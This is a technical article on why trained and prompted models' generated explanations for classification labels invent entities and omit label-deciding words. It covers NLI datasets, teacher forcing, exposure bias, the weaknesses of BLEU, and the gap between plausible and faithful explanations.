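# Why generated explanations invent entities and leave out the words that decide the label

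## How models are trained to explain their own predictions

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" to an email or "negative" to a review. Researchers also train these models to write a sentence giving a reason for the label, which is called an explanation or, interchangeably, a rationale. Two faults recur in these explanations. They mention people or things that are not in the input, and they leave out the few words that would tell a reader which label is right. Both faults are strongly linked to the models' training data and to the order in which the models produce their output.

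### The task and its datasets

Most of the controlled evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). Each input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The correct label is contradiction, which a human annotator explained by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

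That explanation comes from e-SNLI, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues presented in *e-SNLI* (2018). They built it on SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus, which has about 570,000 pairs. SNLI's premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, according to Kumar and Talukdar's *NILE* (2020). For e-SNLI, workers were given a pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation around them. From a hand-graded sample of 1,000, Camburu and colleagues estimated an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment pairs, where workers often gave only one of several reasons or repeated the hypothesis. A generator that imitated these workers perfectly would therefore also leave out some of the reasons for a label.

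Explanations were appealing partly because they are harder than labels to guess from stray clues. A model that receives only the hypothesis gets about two thirds of SNLI labels right, but when Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, only about 7 of the first 100 were correct.

The other dataset, HANS, came out of the same worry about stray clues. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models scored well by using shortcuts based on sentence structure. The broadest is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This usually works in MNLI, a large NLI training set drawn from several genres, where 2,158 examples support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. It fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid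 the actor". Two narrower shortcuts are to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or whenever it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

HANS consists of 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates, each labeled entailment or non-entailment. On half of the pairs, a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The four models they tested, including BERT, then a leading language model from Google, were nearly perfect where the shortcut gave the right answer. Where it gave the wrong one, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These results for 2019 models are now dated, but the templates remain useful because they determine exactly which words can occur in a correct explanation. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote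 explanation templates to go with them and named the extended dataset E-HANS.

### How a generator writes an explanation

The usual generator in this early work is an encoder-decoder. The encoder turns the input x (here the premise and the hypothesis) into vectors of numbers. The decoder then produces the explanation e one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already in place. The probability of the whole explanation is the product of these:

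p(e | x) = ∏ p(e_t | e_<t, x)

Here e_t is the token at position t and e_<t is all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the probability of the human explanations under this formula, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log p(e_t | e_<t, x) over their tokens.

During training, e_<t always comes from the human explanation, even when the model would have produced different words, which is called teacher forcing. In the stick example, suppose that after "Holds a stick implies" the decoder gives its highest probability to "walking", but the annotator wrote "using". The training loss goes up at that position. The mistake doesn't affect later positions, because the decoder next receives the annotator's words, "Holds a stick implies using", and has to predict "hands".

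At test time there is no human explanation, so the decoder receives its own earlier output. "Walking" would therefore stay in the sentence, and every later word would have to follow it. The model stops when it produces a special end token. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake can put the model in a state it never saw in training, and that errors then accumulate. Researchers call this mismatch between training and testing exposure bias.

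The loss measures how closely the model's explanation matches what an annotator wrote about the correct label. It contains no term for how the model arrived at its own label.

### Label first or explanation first

In a predict-then-explain system, the model picks a label y for the input x from p(y | x), then writes an explanation e from p(e | x, y). In an explain-then-predict system, the model writes the explanation from p(e | x), then a classifier picks the label. The classifier may receive both the input and the explanation, p(y | x, e), or only the explanation, p(y | e).

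The generated explanation can influence the label only in explain-then-predict, because in predict-then-explain the model produces the label first. Training on explanations may still shift those labels slightly if the same parameters produce both, but that shift comes from the training data, not from the explanation the user reads.

Camburu and colleagues trained systems that predict the label first and systems that explain first. In the explain-first system, the classifier saw only the explanation. This can work because human explanations usually give the label away, and a classifier given only those explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time. An exception is "A woman is a person", which explains both why a woman in the park entails a person in the park and why it contradicts there being no person in the park. With generated explanations, label accuracy was 81.71%, compared with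 83.96% for the label-first system. In a hand-checked sample, however, 64.27% of the explain-first system's explanations were correct, compared with 34.68% for the label-first system. Some of that gain came from attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder weight individual input words and that the label-first system lacked. Without attention, the explain-first system's figure was 49.8%. The team had also tuned the label-first system only for label accuracy, so the order of the two steps accounts for less of the gain than the raw numbers suggest.

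Kumar and Talukdar doubted that explaining first changes much. Human explanations take different forms for different labels. For example, "Child does not imply daughter" comes from a neutral pair, and "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" comes from an entailment pair. Kumar and Talukdar argue that the generator must already have inferred the label to produce the right form, so the classifier only needs to recognise that form. The explanation does cause the label in such a system, but perhaps only through a phrase like "does not imply", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Their own system, NILE, generates a separate explanation for every possible label and has a second model choose among them. Zhou and Tan gave their classifier the sentence pair along with the explanation, which also makes the label depend less on the explanation, since the classifier can predict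 the label from the pair alone.

A designer also has to choose between one model and two. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a single encoder-decoder, T5, to write label and explanation as one string. For a film review the target might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". In probability theory a joint model has no preferred order, because

p(e, y | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

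WT5 is a single model that predicts a label and then explains it. Its decoder writes the output from left to right, starting with the label. Narang and colleagues conceded that the model could just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

A pipeline consists of two separately trained models, a generator that writes an explanation and a classifier that predicts the label from that explanation alone. Some researchers describe pipelines as faithful by construction because the label has to pass through the explanation. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested how well explanations indicate the label. They trained a classifier on human explanations and then gave it explanations from different sources. On e-SNLI, its accuracy was 97.67% with human explanations, 90.52% with those from a joint model that produces the label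 first, and 89.11% with those from the pipeline's generator, which had learned to explain without ever receiving a label. The gaps were far wider on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, where accuracy was 84.84%, 62.00% and 53.47% respectively. So although the pipeline gives the explanation the most influence over the label, its explanations indicated the correct label least well.

### Explanations by prompting

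Current language models need no special training to explain their predictions and do so when the prompt asks. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, studied an early form of the practice, in which the prompt contains worked examples (32 of them for e-SNLI) with an explanation before or after each label. When the label came first, the explanation a model generated could not affect its answer, though the explanations in the worked examples could. Later models have been tuned to follow instructions, and they explain their decisions in various styles, as *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points to evidence that asking for an explanation can itself change the prediction. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model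 writes out steps before its answer, follows the explain-then-predict formula, as Sun explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Experiments on small trained generators still bear on today's large language models because both learn through teacher forcing. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) calls this method "the implicit standard" for large language models. They learn to predict each token from correct preceding ones, then generate from their own. The error rates of small generators do not carry over, because current models are vastly larger, learn from far more text and often go through reinforcement learning afterwards. A percentage from a 2021 generator is therefore evidence of how a fault arises, but little evidence of how often it happens now.

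### Invention and omission

Inventing entities and leaving out the deciding words are different errors and can occur separately. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) gives a logical way to distinguish them. A generated text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from it. The paper's example is a program that must describe a restaurant with Italian food and low prices.

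| Generated text | Follows from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian restaurant | yes | no | omission (too weak) |
| affordable veggie Italian restaurant | no | yes | hallucination (too strong) |
| veggie restaurant | no | no | both (logically independent) |
| affordable Norwegian restaurant | no | no | both (contradictory) |

An explanation isn't expected to repeat the whole premise. Van Deemter says the same of a summary, which only has to keep the important parts of the input. In an explanation, the important part is whatever determines the label. Omission therefore means that the explanation lacks its label cue, a phrase such as "we do not know" that indicates non-entailment. Invention means that it mentions a person, place or thing absent from the input.

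HANS-style sentences show each error separately. From the premise "the managers who the baker addressed brought the technician", a generator that Zhou and Tan trained produced "the artisans that addressed the baker are still the managers", although the premise mentions no artisans. An omission can occur when the premise is "if the psychologists ran, the programmers existed" and the hypothesis is that the psychologists ran. A good explanation repeats the condition and adds "we do not know whether the psychologists ran". Without that addition, the explanation is still true of the premise, but a reader can't infer the label from it.

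Material from outside the input can be acceptable. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish output that contradicts the source from output that the source can neither support nor contradict. The second kind may be correct background knowledge. For example, the annotator who wrote about the stick mentioned hands, which do not appear in the premise.

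### Factual, consistent, plausible, faithful

People often confuse four further terms for what an explanation gets right. Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual if the input supports it, and consistent if a human reader would infer the predicted label from it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually made its prediction.

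Suppose a classifier answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Given the premise "The artist and the student called the judge" and the hypothesis "The student called the judge", it answers correctly. The explanation "The student was one of the two people who called" is factual, consistent and plausible, but it is unfaithful, because the classifier would also have answered "entailment" to "The judge called the student". The explanation "The nurse and the student called the judge" is not factual, because the premise mentions no nurse, but the label still follows from it, and a reader who does not check the premise may be satisfied. "The artist called the judge" is factual but inconsistent with the label, because it gives no information about the student. The faithful explanation would be "Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise", which is true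 but would persuade hardly anyone.

Real explanations can also be consistent with a model's answer without being factual. Ye and Durrett tested InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, on a synthetic question-answering task. When the model answered before explaining, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent with its answer, but only 51.6% were factual. They did not score factuality on e-SNLI because so many of the explanations rely on common knowledge that the sentence pair neither confirms nor rules out.

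Papers use "faithfulness" and "factuality" in different senses. In the hallucination literature that Ji and colleagues survey, "faithfulness" means being true to the source text and "factuality" means being true of the world. Ye and Durrett use "factuality" for something close to the first of these.

Faithfulness is the only one of the four properties that a reader cannot check by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. Researchers have since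 devised many indirect tests, but these rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results for the same model. In 2026, Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

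## The experiment that measured invented people and missing key phrases

In 2021, Zhou and Tan mainly tested whether explanations help a model cope with unfamiliar sentences. The generated ones did not, and the paper appeared at a workshop for negative results. To find out what had gone wrong, they counted the explanations' invented people and their omissions of the phrases that decide the label. Unlike unfaithfulness, both faults are visible in the explanation itself, and a short program can count them when the sentences come from templates.

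### The dataset and the four tests

HANS has 30 kinds of sentence pair, ten for each of the three shortcuts it tests, with a few templates for each kind. For E-HANS, Zhou and Tan used 118 templates. A template fixes the grammar of a pair and leaves gaps for words such as nouns and verbs, and the explanation reuses the nouns that fill those gaps. For example, the premise "the scientists that talked thanked the psychotherapists" and the hypothesis "the scientists thanked the psychotherapists" come with the explanation "the scientists that talked are still the scientists". If a generated explanation mentions a person who isn't in the sentence pair, that is therefore an error rather than background knowledge.

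The label can depend on one word. "Though the president voted, the musician existed" entails that the president voted, and the E-HANS explanation is "though suggests the president voted happened". Replacing "though" with "if" changes the label to non-entailment, and the explanation must then include the cue "we do not know".

Zhou and Tan divided the templates at random into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test set. They generated k sentence pairs from every training template, with k between 1 and 16. At k = 16 this gives about 1,500 training pairs, compared with hundreds of thousands in e-SNLI. They kept k small because, in practice, few people have many annotated examples from an unfamiliar source.

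They also enlarged the HANS vocabulary and reserved some of the words for testing. This gave them four tests, each with 300 pairs per template: seen words in seen templates (the easiest), unseen words in seen templates, seen words in unseen templates, and unseen words in unseen templates.

The generator was an encoder-decoder built from BERT, and the classifier was a second BERT model. A baseline classifier received the sentence pair without an explanation. Zhou and Tan also tried pretraining on e-SNLI before the few-shot training.

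### High scores, worse predictions

Zhou and Tan graded the explanations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. At k = 16, BLEU for seen words was above 90 on seen templates and above 60 on unseen ones. For unseen words, it was about 20 without e-SNLI pretraining and above 40 with it.

Even where BLEU was high, the classifier that received the generated explanations was less accurate than the baseline. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhou and Tan supplied the true explanations instead, so the classifier could use good explanations.

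The classifier may have achieved that gain only by recognising stock phrases, a possibility Kumar and Talukdar raised, rather than by using the reasoning. The classifier's score on the development data peaked almost at once, so Zhou and Tan trained it for only 200 steps, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. Reliance on stock phrases would explain why it learned so much faster.

Explanations have done better in other set-ups. *FLamE* (Zhou, 2023) raised accuracy on NLI by training a smaller model on explanations from GPT-3. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks and found that adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt often raises accuracy on classification tasks. These explanations were much easier to write because their writers, human or machine, knew the correct label, whereas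 Zhou and Tan's generator had to explain a new pair without it. Some of the benefit also remained when Dhaini and colleagues randomly swapped the explanations among the examples, so it can't all have come from explanations that fit their examples.

### Invented people

Zhou and Tan measured the share of generated explanations that mention a person or place not in the sentence pair. For unseen words, it was 99%, and it fell to about 60% after pretraining on e-SNLI. For seen words, it was above 50% at k = 4 and close to zero at k = 16 with pretraining.

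One of the paper's examples uses unseen words in a seen template, at k = 16. The premise is "the chaplains near the singer needed the author" and the hypothesis is "the chaplains needed the author". The hypothesis follows because "near the singer" only specifies which chaplains. The true explanation is "the chaplains near the singer are still the chaplains".

The generator wrote that "the psychologists are in front of the musician" and "the strategists helped the writer", and finished with "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer". None of these people are in the input, and the explanation leaves out the chaplains, the singer and the author, who are. The final clause also signals the wrong label and doesn't fit the rest of the explanation, which doesn't mention any illustrators before that point.

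The substituted words are still related to the originals. "In front of" and "near" both describe positions, and "musician" is close in meaning to "singer", as "writer" is to "author". In another example with unseen words, the decoder replaced "senators" and "nurses" with "presidents" and "psychiatrists". A few examples can't prove much, but it looks as if the decoder had a rough representation of each noun's meaning and produced a familiar word with a similar meaning.

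The same generator made no errors on a very similar pair whose words it had seen in training. For the premise "the directors in front of the analysts avoided the designer", it wrote "the directors in front of the analysts are still the directors". So it had learned how to explain this kind of sentence, and unfamiliar words were enough to make it get both the names and the words that decide the label wrong.

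The count covers only invented people and places, so it misses explanations that are false in other ways. From "the musician by the psychiatrists offended the strategists", a generator trained at k = 4 produced "the strategists offended the musician". Everyone in that clause appears in the premise, but the generator reversed who offended whom. The rate of false explanations must therefore be higher than the rate of invention.

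The percentages come from an unusual setting. Almost every noun in these sentences is a profession, and almost any profession fits in any gap, so the surrounding words give the decoder little help in choosing the right one, less than they would in ordinary text. The generator had also seen very few examples, and the drop from 99% to about 60% after e-SNLI pretraining suggests that more data would have prevented many of the inventions.

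### The phrase that marks the label

Zhou and Tan measured omissions by calculating precision and recall for the phrase "we do not know". Precision is the share of generated explanations with the phrase whose true explanation also has it. Recall is the share of true explanations with the phrase whose generated counterpart also has it. They report that precision was 100% while recall fell. On these figures, the generator never used the phrase wrongly but often left it out.

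The paper's examples contradict this. Its appendix has eight generated explanations, one for each of the four tests at both k = 4 and k = 16. In all eight pairs the hypothesis follows from the premise, and none of the true explanations contains "we do not know". Six of the generated ones do, including the one about the chaplains, although a precision of 100% would mean that none did.

The paper may have swapped precision and recall. If recall was 100% and precision fell, the generator was adding the phrase where it didn't belong, as it does in the examples. The fault would then be an extra phrase rather than a missing one, which would change the finding considerably. Eight examples are too few to show whether the measures were swapped, but they are enough to rule out the figure as stated.

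The examples do show a different omission. All eight true explanations depend on the word "still", as in "are still the chaplains", and five of the generated ones lack it. One of the three that have it contradicts itself, concluding that "the technician encouraged the worker" and then adding that "we do not know whether the technician encouraged the worker". This experiment gives much firmer evidence of invention than of omission.

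### What BLEU misses

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it serves as a cheap substitute for human graders. It compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

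BLEU = BP · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

If the generated text has c tokens and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. This gives a number between 0 and 1, which researchers often multiply by 100.

One of the true explanations in E-HANS is "the programmers existed if the psychologists ran, we do not know whether the psychologists ..." It has 17 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. Suppose a generator reproduces it but leaves out "not". All 16 remaining tokens occur in the reference, so p_1 is 16/16. Of the 15 two-token sequences, only "do know" is new, so p_2 is 14/15. Two of the 14 three-token sequences and three of the 13 four-token sequences contain "do know", so p_3 is 12/14 and p_4 is 10/13. The geometric mean is 0.886 and the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 17/16), or 0.94. The BLEU score is 83, although the explanation no longer contains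 its cue for non-entailment.

The table gives the same calculation for three other changes.

| Change to the reference | p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4 | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" deleted | 16/16, 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 | 0.94 | 83 |
| "programmers" replaced by "bakers" | 16/17, 14/16, 13/15, 12/14 | 1 | 88 |
| "do not know" replaced by "cannot tell" | 14/16, 12/15, 10/14, 8/13 | 0.94 | 70 |
| everything from the comma to "ran" deleted | 8/8, 7/7, 6/6, 5/5 | 0.32 | 32 |

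The explanation with the invented bakers gets the highest score, and "we cannot tell whether", which is correct, scores lower than either of the first two. The score also depends on the position of the replaced word. Replacing the first "psychologists" with "bakers" gives 83 instead of 88 because that word is further from the edge of the sentence and so belongs to more n-grams.

A test set can therefore score above 90 BLEU even when many of its explanations contain invented entities. If half the explanations were perfect and the other half each had one substitution like the bakers, the set would still score about 94.

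In the last row of the table, the generator left out the entire clause containing the label cue. The remaining text matches the reference, so the precisions are perfect and only the brevity penalty lowers the score. But BLEU normally applies that penalty to the total length of all outputs, so overlong explanations can make up for truncated ones. For example, the explanation about the chaplains has 24 words, while the true one has 9.

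*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) had already pointed out that BLEU weights every word equally, so losing a content word lowers the score no more than losing a function word. Its examples include two translations of a sentence about Kharazi, an Iranian politician who was going to boycott a conference. One had 27 matching words and ten matching four-word sequences but failed to convey the boycott. The other had 24 and 12, and included the words "will not attend". Two judges rated how much of the meaning each translation kept on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the first a 3 and a 2 and the second a 5 and a 4.

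BLEU can also give good free-form explanations low scores, because they can share few words. Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each test pair in e-SNLI. When they scored the third against the other two, BLEU was only 22.51. Their label-first generator scored 22.40, almost the same as the human explanations, though only about a third of its explanations were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task.

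Others kept using BLEU. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) describes it as a typical score for explainable NLI systems but a loose measure of explanation quality. Newer automatic scores are not much better, at least for explanations about images. *e-ViL* (2021) compared several automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. METEOR and BERTScore did best, but their highest correlation with the ratings was 0.293, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking. On one dataset, BLEU had no significant correlation with the ratings.

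### Explanations for 19 unfamiliar datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger study, *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, using mostly natural text instead of templates. They trained models to produce a label followed by an explanation, then tested them on 19 datasets they had not used for training. Nine are NLI datasets, including HANS, six are for fact-checking, and four are for detecting false statements in machine-written summaries.

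Yang and colleagues used two fairly small models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, because their pretraining data was public. They trained the models on explanations from either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations were written by GPT-3. They varied the number of training examples from 1 to 128 per label, tried several ways of choosing them, and also trained on the full datasets, which produced 704 models in total. A few examples were often enough. Training OLMo on all of e-SNLI ruined its explanations, one of which was "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard".

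Most of the 19 datasets have no human explanations to serve as a reference, so BLEU can't be used on them. Yang and colleagues therefore compared four automatic scores that need no reference. For each of 1,560 explanations, generated by 13 of the models on three of the datasets, they asked three people whether it justified the correct label. The Acceptability score agreed best with their answers, with a correlation of 0.484. It comes from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on human judgments of explanations for SNLI. Themis, a more general evaluator based on Llama 3, reached 0.387, and the other two scores had much lower correlations.

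A correlation of 0.484 is moderate, but human ratings are unstable. For one sentence pair, three of the models produced exactly the same explanation, that "the relevant information about the claim is lacking in the context". Different raters gave it 0.889, 0.778 and 0.222 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no automatic score could match all three.

The raters' most frequent complaint was that an explanation was trivial and merely repeated one of the sentences. The second was insufficient justification, and the third was content that was not in the premise. So both faults from E-HANS also occur in natural text, though neither is the most common one. One T5 model's explanation also contained a misplaced label cue. The model correctly predicted that a premise about Guns N' Roses entailed the hypothesis that they are an American hard rock band, but its explanation repeated the hypothesis and then added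 "however it does not say whether it is a rock band".

Models with better label predictions generally had higher Acceptability scores. Yang and colleagues found the same link within a single model, where low-scoring explanations tended to accompany wrong labels. Part of this link may arise because the scoring model always received the correct label, even when the model under test had predicted a different one. A good argument for a wrong label will look like a poor argument for the correct one. The human ratings can't show how large this effect is, because they cover only explanations for correct predictions.

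The link is also weak within individual datasets. These are the HANS results for the four models that Yang and colleagues compared in detail. Macro F1 measures label prediction, giving equal weight to each label. Both columns use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and training data | Macro F1 on HANS | Acceptability on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 43.3 | 27.6 |
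| OLMo, 128 examples per label from e-SNLI | 51.7 | 24.0 |
| OLMo, 128 examples per label from e-FEVER | 65.9 | 27.8 |

The two models trained on e-FEVER differ by more than 22 points in label prediction, but their explanations get almost the same score. T5 trained on e-SNLI gave the best explanations, though it was only second best at predicting the label. Its explanations may have had an advantage because the Acceptability model was also trained on explanations for SNLI.

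## Why a trained generator writes names that are not in the input

The generator that Zhou and Tan trained invented a person in almost every explanation about nouns it had not seen in training. It rarely did so with familiar nouns and enough examples. This suggests that it had learned which nouns belong in explanations and which input noun goes with which output noun, but not a general rule for copying nouns from the input.

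### Filling a slot with training nouns

The first noun in the true explanation "the chaplains near the singer are still the chaplains" fills a slot, "the ___ near the singer". In similar training explanations, a noun from the sentence pair fills this slot, and the loss there is −ln p(noun). BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so a decoder that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of about 10.3. If the training set uses 50 nouns equally often, each a single token, a decoder can cut this loss to 3.9 by giving each noun a probability of 1/50, without using the input.

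To reduce the loss further, the decoder has to use the input. It could learn to copy the noun in the matching position in the premise, or it could learn 50 separate associations, so that "directors" in the premise leads to "directors" in the explanation, and "bakers" to "bakers". Either solution brings the loss close to zero on the training nouns, so the loss doesn't favor copying. The two solutions differ only at test time, when the premise contains a new noun such as "chaplains". Copying would still work, but a decoder that learned the 50 associations has none for "chaplains" and produces a noun from training instead.

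Training also directly lowers the scores of unseen nouns. The gradient of the loss for the score of a word v is p(v) − y(v), where y(v) is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others, so each step lowers the scores of all the incorrect words. Zhou and Tan trained the generator for 2,000 steps with 16 explanations per step, and "chaplains" was never the correct word.

The generator seems to have learned nouns one by one instead of learning to copy them from the input. This is an inference from its output, because Zhou and Tan did not look inside the generator, but the errors fit it well. A generator that had learned to copy should handle unseen nouns nearly as well as seen ones. Even after pretraining on e-SNLI, this one invented people far more often when the words were unseen. At k = 4, it often invented people with seen words too, as expected if it had to learn each noun separately.

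At least some of the invented names also come from the training vocabulary. In the paper's four examples with unseen words, the generator produced 12 different nouns that occur in none of the four inputs. At least six of them (baker, musician, planner, programmer, psychiatrist and strategist) occur in the inputs of the paper's examples with seen words, so they belong to the training vocabulary.

Neural networks often respond to unfamiliar inputs with a default answer. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested models on increasingly unfamiliar versions of seven image datasets and one text dataset. Predictions tended to move towards the best answer a model could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in training. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so constants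 in the network largely determined the output. A decoder choosing a noun is in effect a classifier, so its default would be the frequency of each noun in that slot in training.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) limits this result to networks whose outputs or internal values are bounded, which includes decoders that output probabilities. Networks that predict an unbounded number can diverge instead. The paper considers the plausible default more dangerous in some respects because people are less likely to suspect it. Writing "psychologists" in place of "chaplains" is an example. But the drift in E-HANS was incomplete, because some of the invented nouns were close in meaning to the ones they replaced.

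### Why a larger vocabulary encourages copying

If the small set of nouns causes the problem, a larger set should help even without more training examples. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that it did in a simpler task, described in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022). They used SCAN, a dataset in which a model translates commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. The verb "jump" occurs in training only on its own, and the test consists of longer commands that contain it. Standard models get almost none of the test right when trained on the original data, which has three other verbs of this kind.

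Patel and colleagues added new verbs that followed the same rules, such as "swim" and "clap", and removed old examples to keep the training set from growing. Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until it was nearly perfect. But the models still did poorly when most of the verbs had only one longer command each, so the improvement came from training on many verbs, each in several contexts. E-HANS is harder in one respect, because "jump" appears once in the training data and "chaplains" never does.

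A designer can also build the word-to-word link into the model. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) added a translation lexicon to the decoder, and most versions reached 99% accuracy on the same "jump" test in at least one run.

Another of Patel and colleagues' experiments may explain why pretraining on e-SNLI, with its much more varied vocabulary, still left so many inventions. They pretrained a model on 50 verbs and then trained it on the original SCAN data. It did very badly on the test when all its parameters could change, but almost perfectly when only the embedding and output layers could. Training on a narrow vocabulary had apparently overwritten an ability the model already had. The few-shot training on E-HANS could also have overwritten whatever copying the generator had learned from e-SNLI, though Zhou and Tan did not try freezing any layers.

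Work on image labelling also links variety to the use of context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), training on more classes made models better at using labels supplied in the input and worse at recalling labels from memory. According to *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), models memorise items that recur often, and learn to use the context when there are many different items, each too rare to memorise but predictable from the context. E-HANS has few professions and each appears often, which favours memorising.

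Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved a related result for a one-layer transformer, the architecture that BERT and today's language models use in many layers. The model had to find an earlier occurrence of a marker token and copy the token after it. Each training sequence had ℓ filler tokens before the first marker and its answer, and another ℓ between the answer and the second marker. The model could therefore find the answer from its position alone. Whether it did so depended on

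R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. R is 1 if all sequences have the same length, and about 0.14 if the lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. Below a certain threshold the model learned to copy, and above it the model learned the positions and failed on sequences with unequal gaps. The threshold falls as the number of possible markers grows. This proof concerns variety in positions, not in nouns, so it supports the account of E-HANS only by analogy.

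### One wrong name becomes context

A slot filled from memory explains the first wrong name. Exposure bias may explain some of the later ones. In one of Zhou and Tan's examples, the premise is "the professor who deceived the athletes called the doctors", and the true explanation is that the professor who deceived the athletes "is still the professor". A generator trained at k = 4 wrote "the psychiatrists who the president offended is still the psychiatrist". The error could have developed as follows:

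1. After "the", the decoder has to name the professor. It has never produced that noun, so it writes "psychiatrists". The preceding text is still correct at this point, so exposure bias plays no part.
2. The decoder now receives "the psychiatrists" together with a premise about a professor. In training, the nouns in the preceding text always matched the premise, so the decoder never had to choose between them.
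3. After "still the", the decoder needs the first noun again. It could take it from the premise or from its own sentence, which were equally reliable in training. It writes "psychiatrist", which matches its own sentence.

The premise may still have had some effect, since "is" and the singular "psychiatrist" agree with "professor", not with "psychiatrists". A decoder can also recover completely, as in "the artisans that addressed the baker are still the managers", where the first noun is invented but the last comes from the premise.

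Exposure bias can therefore make one invented name lead to more, but it can't produce the first one after a correct beginning. It also adds little to the 99% figure, because an explanation with one invention counts the same as an explanation with several. A direct test would supply the correct first noun and count the inventions after it, but Zhou and Tan report no such test. The best evidence on exposure bias comes from other tasks.

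### Translation outside the training domain

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English systems on medical texts and tested them on other medical texts, IT and legal texts, the Koran and film subtitles. Human raters counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. With standard training, 1–2% of the medical translations were hallucinations, compared with 33–35% of the translations of the other texts.

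Some of the hallucinations clearly came from the training domain. One line from the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", which belongs in a medicine leaflet. This resembles the invented professions in E-HANS, except that here the system replaced a whole sentence.

To test the role of exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich continued the training with minimum risk training (MRT). In MRT, unlike in standard teacher forcing, the model generates complete translations itself, and training reduces their expected loss:

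Risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here x is the source sentence, y the reference, ỹ a translation from the model, and Δ a measure of how far ỹ is from y. Suppose the model produces a bad candidate with probability 0.6 and loss 0.7, and a good one with probability 0.4 and loss 0.1. The risk is 0.6 · 0.7 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.46. Training lowers the risk by shifting probability towards the good candidate. For example, swapping the two probabilities would lower it to 0.34. The model conditions on its own words when generating both candidates, so it also learns what to do after a mistake. Wang and Sennrich sampled four candidates per sentence, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and used 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score as the loss.

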